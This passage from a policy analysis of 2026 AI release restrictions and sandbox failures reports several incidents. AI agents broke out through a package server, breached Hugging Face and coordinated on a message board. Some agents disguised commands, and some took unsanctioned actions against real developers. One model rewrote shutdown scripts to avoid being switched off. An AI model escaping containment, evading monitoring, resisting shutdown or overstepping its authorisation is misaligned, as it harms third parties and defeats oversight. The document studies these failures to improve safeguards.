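Many cybersecurity experts objected. According to WPXI, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. He found no risk beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could use one of those models instead, and the suspension prevented almost no harm.

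Honest users probably lost more from the suspension than attackers did. Both could switch to rival models, but a model that is no better than its rivals at hacking can still be much better at other work. The objection is weaker for Mythos 5. Stamos was talking about Fable, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, and his finding is little evidence of what people could do with the same model under lighter safeguards.

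Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. A rule against foreign users would exclude a hospital in Lisbon but not a criminal in Ohio. The rule makes more sense if the government is mainly worried about foreign intelligence agencies, but those agencies are the users most able to obtain an American's login.

Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners that the administration had approved. OpenAI did not think the model crossed the company's own risk threshold, and described it as better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks. This conjunctive dependency is a good reason to begin with a small release, since a developer can't test every tool that customers might connect. Partners would find some of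 these combinations in a few weeks, but probably not the ones that only an attacker would think of.

### Astra and the limits of a threshold

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after placing it at Critical, the highest threshold in its framework. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. OpenAI's framework allows it to release a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the safety of the release depends on how well those safeguards work.

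In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, to the public. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. These are faults of propensity, and OpenAI did not say that the new version had any dangerous skill that GPT-6 Astra lacked.

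Jain described a tradeoff involving "laziness". An agent that stops whenever it meets an obstacle stays within its limits but leaves the work unfinished, while one that keeps looking for a way around it may use access nobody meant it to use. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Cao and colleagues found the same tradeoff in tests that offered agents tempting shortcuts.

A capability threshold can't detect this kind of fault, but the fault matters more in a more capable model. A weak model that ignores its limits may read a file it should have left alone, while one that can break into well-defended networks may get into another company's computers, as test versions of OpenAI's models had done that summer. A developer who relies on a model's good behaviour therefore needs stronger evidence of it as the model becomes more capable.

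Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This limit on access works even if nobody has corrected a model's tendency to overstep, provided that the model can't find another route out.

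### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these options. *The problem with DeepSeek*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could generate images of child sexual abuse. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

The newsletter was criticising the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests beforehand. It said that v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that DeepSeek should have checked. Such omissions were common. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only about 31 (3.6 per cent) of 857 models from nine leading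 Chinese companies.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy on systemic risks. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. This list is in some respects broader than OpenAI's. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left autonomous replication as a subject for research, without thresholds.

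DeepSeek's levels are relative to other models. For each kind of risk, let c be the new model's ability, o that of the strongest existing open-weight model, and f that of the best model of any kind. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions for publishing the weights:

- **L1** (c < o): DeepSeek may publish them.
- **L2** (o ≤ c < f): DeepSeek must first compare the risk with its *red lines*, the levels of risk it considers unacceptable, take strict measures to reduce the risk, and obtain explicit approval. It should also consider releasing the model in stages.
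- **L3** (c ≥ f): DeepSeek may not publish them unless it can document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

DeepSeek gives a model a separate level for each risk, so one that is mediocre overall could still be L3 for hacking. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model online does not include approval to publish its weights, and DeepSeek has not yet closed any particular model.

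Relative levels make sense because publishing a hacking model gives attackers little if a better one is already free to download, but a model's level can fall while the danger stays the same. In April 2026, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been at L3. After GPT-6 Astra raised the frontier, the same model would have been at L2, although it could still take over a weakly defended company network. If another developer then published a slightly stronger model, the first model would fall to L1, so one careless release can lower the requirements for everybody who uses such a rule.

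OpenAI's framework has a similar provision. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. DeepSeek's red lines could have the same moderating effect at L2 and L3, because they don't depend on other models. But according to Actualno, they are based mainly on expert judgement, so it is hard to predict which models they would stop.

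The policy's most useful requirement is that every model intended for download be tested without DeepSeek's online filters, which don't come with the weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, shows how much difference the filters make. An independent evaluator paid by DeepSeek tested one of the company's models with and without additional guardrails. Determined attempts to bypass the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the kind of risk, with the largest gain in biology.

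Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open models in every area it tested, which would put it at L1 throughout. The model could still help users find and exploit software flaws, and it beat human baselines on some biology tests. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them, though Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often recognised such tests. A model at L1 can therefore be harmful even though it adds little to what is already available.

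Testing without filters also doesn't cover everything a downloader can do, because a downloader can retrain the model. Concordia AI couldn't do this because it tested the model through DeepSeek's online interface. To estimate what people could do with an open model, testers should also fine-tune it, as Clymer and colleagues recommend for inability arguments.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive and one that is also inclined to do so. This distinction is useful for an online service, where the company controls the model's training. It offers much less reassurance about published weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to be inclined to deceive.

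Actualno reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have tried to make the weights themselves safer by releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. This helps less if further training can easily restore those abilities, and the experiments on unlearning suggest that it might.

### How long a restriction can last

A restriction stops limiting access to an ability once another developer offers the same ability without one. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, gives the earlier example of DeepSeek, which released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model that used a new method to think harder.

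Applying AISI's range to the 2026 releases gives these rough dates for an open model with similar cyber abilities:

| Closed model | First release | Open equivalent after 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

Concordia AI tested a version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This suggests that DeepSeek, at least, was not ahead of the estimated schedule. It doesn't show that the estimate was too short, because stronger open models existed and a live target is probably harder to attack than the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in April.

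The lag can also be expressed as a difference in skill. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task a model can complete grows by a factor of 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, in 4 months and 2^(7/4.7), or about 2.8, in 7 months. If the best closed model can complete tasks that take an expert 10 hours, the best open model should be able to complete tasks that take an expert about 3.5 to 5.5 hours. Restricting a model's release therefore keeps the hardest attacks out of reach for a while, but many crimes can be committed without them.

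These estimates assume that everyone continues at the same pace. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. If the open developers don't slow down as well, a two-month delay could cut a four-month lead in half, leaving Anthropic's partners less time to prepare for other developers' models.

DeepSeek's policy might lengthen the lag slightly by discouraging it from publishing a model that matches the frontier. But once closed developers move ahead, the same model falls to L2, and DeepSeek can publish it after further checks. The policy is therefore more likely to preserve a gap of several months than to stop open models from eventually reaching any capability level.

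Four months is not much time to repair the world's software. A company can often fix a flaw in a few days, but hospitals and factories may take months to install the fix, and some old equipment can't be updated at all. Restricted access is more useful when it is repeated, because defenders who receive each new model several months before attackers have an equivalent can keep finding flaws first. They must also repair the flaws as fast as they find them.

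In biology, a few months' head start does less good, because weaknesses in the human immune system can't be patched like software, and vaccines, better ventilation and controls on the sale of DNA take years to put in place. Briefly delaying access to dangerous biological knowledge still helps, but mostly by preventing misuse during those months. This makes it more important to keep such knowledge out of open models altogether, and filtering the training data has worked best for that.

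### Who decides

Companies have so far made most of these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews a model's safeguards and recommends whether to release it, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. At DeepSeek, a committee of at least seven people must approve publishing the weights of any model at L2 or above. Its members come from management, safety, law, policy, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts.

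These people know the models best, but their employers lose money when they say no to a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, so the internal process can stop a release. But GPT-6.2 followed less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company under that pressure may be honest about a clear failure but still decide close cases in its own favor.

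A government has less commercial interest in a release than the developer does, and it may know about secret attack methods that the developer's testers don't. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Open models need months to catch up, so the review need not take away much of a developer's lead.

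The handling of Fable 5 is a less encouraging precedent. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk, and Anthropic had sued. The dispute does not prove that the directive was a punishment, and officials had been worried about Mythos since the spring. But without a published threshold and test results, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was made for security or political reasons. OpenAI complied with the request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol but objected that such a government process should not become "the long-term default".

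China's government may also restrict access by nationality. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reported that officials had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign use of the most advanced Chinese models. The stated aims were to protect national security and keep control of the technology. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Nobody can keep a public download inside one country, so an effective limit would probably require these companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models. That might lengthen the lag more than DeepSeek's own policy would. It would also take those models away from researchers and small companies abroad, who have no say in the decision.

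## Incidents in which limits on access failed

A developer that offers a model to only a few customers still has to train and test it, usually on computers the developer believes are cut off from the internet. In 2026, several of these beliefs turned out to be false. A reachability analysis depends on an accurate list of what connects to what, so these failures help show how such lists go wrong and how long the mistakes last.

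### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while being tested. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant the agents to have no access to the internet or to each other. They could install software packages from a server that OpenAI ran internally, and that server could go online to download them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report by OpenAI give this sequence:

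| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes on the package server, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the server | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Brought the server down with their traffic | Took it offline and closed the known routes |
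| 8–13 July | Reached the internet through a new flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Had resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and traced the breach to its own agents |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began and 55 days after they first reached the internet. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

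Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert that finally led to the discovery came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was unrelated to how they got into Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

The agents could exchange notes because of a design mistake. OpenAI had given them all the same login to a server that any of them could write to, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw. Reaching the internet took more skill, because they had to find previously unknown flaws in the server.

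Even so, a cautious analysis could have identified the route to the internet in advance. The agents could send requests to the server, and the server could go online, so the internet was always within their potential authority. OpenAI relied on the server to do nothing except fetch packages. Once the agents found a way to make it send other requests, it became a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing records. Reading the agents' own code before deployment, as ACaM does, would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in another company's software.

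Closing the known routes kept the agents off the internet for only a few days. Patching was a poor safeguard here, though it might work for longer against agents that are worse at finding flaws.

### Many agents and one way out

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

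That is not very reassuring, because the limit had to hold against every agent. If each of 20,000 independent agents had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one got out would be about 86 per cent, and it could then use a message board to tell the others how.

The agents also pooled what they found. One found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board for others to use. METR concluded that working together let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's technical report warns of attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Spera's closure model predicts this kind of failure, but only an analyst who knew that the agents could pool their findings would have thought to analyse the agents together.

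METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. All the disguises they saw were small, but they should worry a developer that relies on such transcripts to learn what its agents have reached.

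Some security experts draw a more modest lesson. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the consultant Jen Waltz argues that the sandbox worked as designed and that the environment around it failed. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance calls it "a sandbox with a hole". They are right that the incident doesn't refute isolation in general. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to go online, and it got out only through the package server. But that agent, like another before it, had already taken over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, so the sandbox did not work perfectly either. For a claim about what an agent can reach, it doesn't matter whether the flaw is in the sandbox or in the environment around it.

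### Misconfigured limits

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to the Anadolu news agency. The breaches took skill, but the models could attempt them only because the tests were set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, so the earliest problem became public three to four months later.

OpenAI had a similar failure after strengthening its defences. It had removed the package server from its research environment after the July breach. This was a better remedy than patching the server, which could have left undiscovered flaws. But on 20 September, another model in training got online through a gap that OpenAI had overlooked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including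 one about the capital of France.

Detection was much faster this time, and a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. In that time, an agent could do something much more harmful than ask about Paris.

The Straits Times mentions that OpenAI's models had also disrupted an Australian government website. It was the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The disruption happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government in September. For about two months, then, OpenAI was wrong about what its models had reached, and the government was wrong for some time after that.

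After the September failure, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and attacked its own research systems to look for other gaps. According to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*, these tests found more misconfigurations and more previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had just spent two months repairing the same systems, but they still had weaknesses that no incident had revealed.

When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI kept its most advanced models off the live internet, and it intends to do so until its safeguards improve. It now requires limits on access to hold even when an agent makes "sustained, sophisticated attempts" to get past them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, repeats the rule of "no live internet access" in frontier training. It also warns against relying on "sandboxing alone" and describes combining it with training for better behaviour,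 safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. It covers the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as well.

Adding layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Two independent controls that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred, but if they depend on the same component, they may fail together one time in ten. In July, OpenAI's block on internet access and its separation between agents both depended on the package server, so they gave less protection than two independent controls would have.

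### Similar access, different behaviour

In the same month, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise in which the agents had internet access from the start. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. It left the internet on so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and it switched off the models' cyber filters. The models did not have to break out of anything to get online, as Moon (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

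In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for part of the exercise. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the first run, and contained the incident within about an hour.

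AISI knew the agents could reach the internet, because it had given them access on purpose, but it misjudged what they would do there. It had never seen an agent target real people in this way, so it would have greatly underestimated the risk if it had based an estimate on its earlier tests.

The totals of 17 and two are not a fair comparison, because the models did not all have the same number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives Mythos 5's share as 43 runs, with unsanctioned actions in nine. That leaves 79 runs for the other six models and one run with unsanctioned actions, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's:

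| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| The other six models together | 79 | 1 | 1.3% |

If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance of Mythos 5 having nine or more of the ten bad runs would have been about 1 in 3,000. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left login details in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. The gap is still too large to be due to chance.

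The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol in particular behaves better than Mythos 5 is much weaker. If the six models had shared the 79 runs equally, each would have had about 13 runs. One bad run in 13 would be a rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 to 36 per cent, which includes Mythos 5's rate.

With the internet connected, a reachability analysis would have put every public website and every software project that accepts contributions in the reachable set for all seven models. That is correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the models. Comparing their propensities is more useful for that choice, at least for work that needs the internet and so can't be made safe by disconnecting it.

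Some of the difference may come from skill, since a model that can't write convincing malicious code has less to gain from trying to plant it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that recreated the exercise in simulation, suggests that propensity also played a part. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. Testing whether a model knows the limits therefore gives poor evidence that it will keep to them.

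Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies. Choosing a better-behaved model also reduces the risk but does not remove it. A company that ran such an exercise 1,000 times should expect unsanctioned actions in about 13 runs at a rate of 1.3 per cent, and in about 210 at Mythos 5's rate.

### Counting the limits that held

It is hard to estimate how often limits on access fail, because only failures make the news. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that its attorney general called the Hugging Face breach just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI disputes the lawsuit's allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Even if the figure of 80 is right, the failure rate depends on how many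 agents OpenAI ran in sandboxes. It would be one in a hundred for 8,000 agents and one in a million for 80 million.

Limits that hold usually come to light only when someone investigates a related failure, and a count of incidents would leave them out. OpenAI's technical report mentions, for example, that after one GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a server, Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. Another agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but Modal confirmed that the isolation between its customers held.

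The conditions were also unusually demanding. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and many of its exercises were impossible. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents with no honest way to succeed had more reason to look for a dishonest one. An assistant that adds orders to a database is less skilled, faces less pressure and has far fewer routes to try, so its limits should fail less often. But a criminal using a model like the prototype could deliberately set it an impossible task.

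But the count probably also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. If OpenAI needed about two months to learn of the Medicare disruption, there were probably other incidents at any given time that it had not yet found. AISI has gone back through about 40,000 transcripts of its earlier evaluations, which is a good way to look for unnoticed failures if the transcripts are accurate.

Deliberate tests could measure both how many attempts get past a limit and how many it stops. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR can publish how many escape attempts the company's safeguards stopped and how many they missed, outsiders will be able to calculate a failure rate for the first time.
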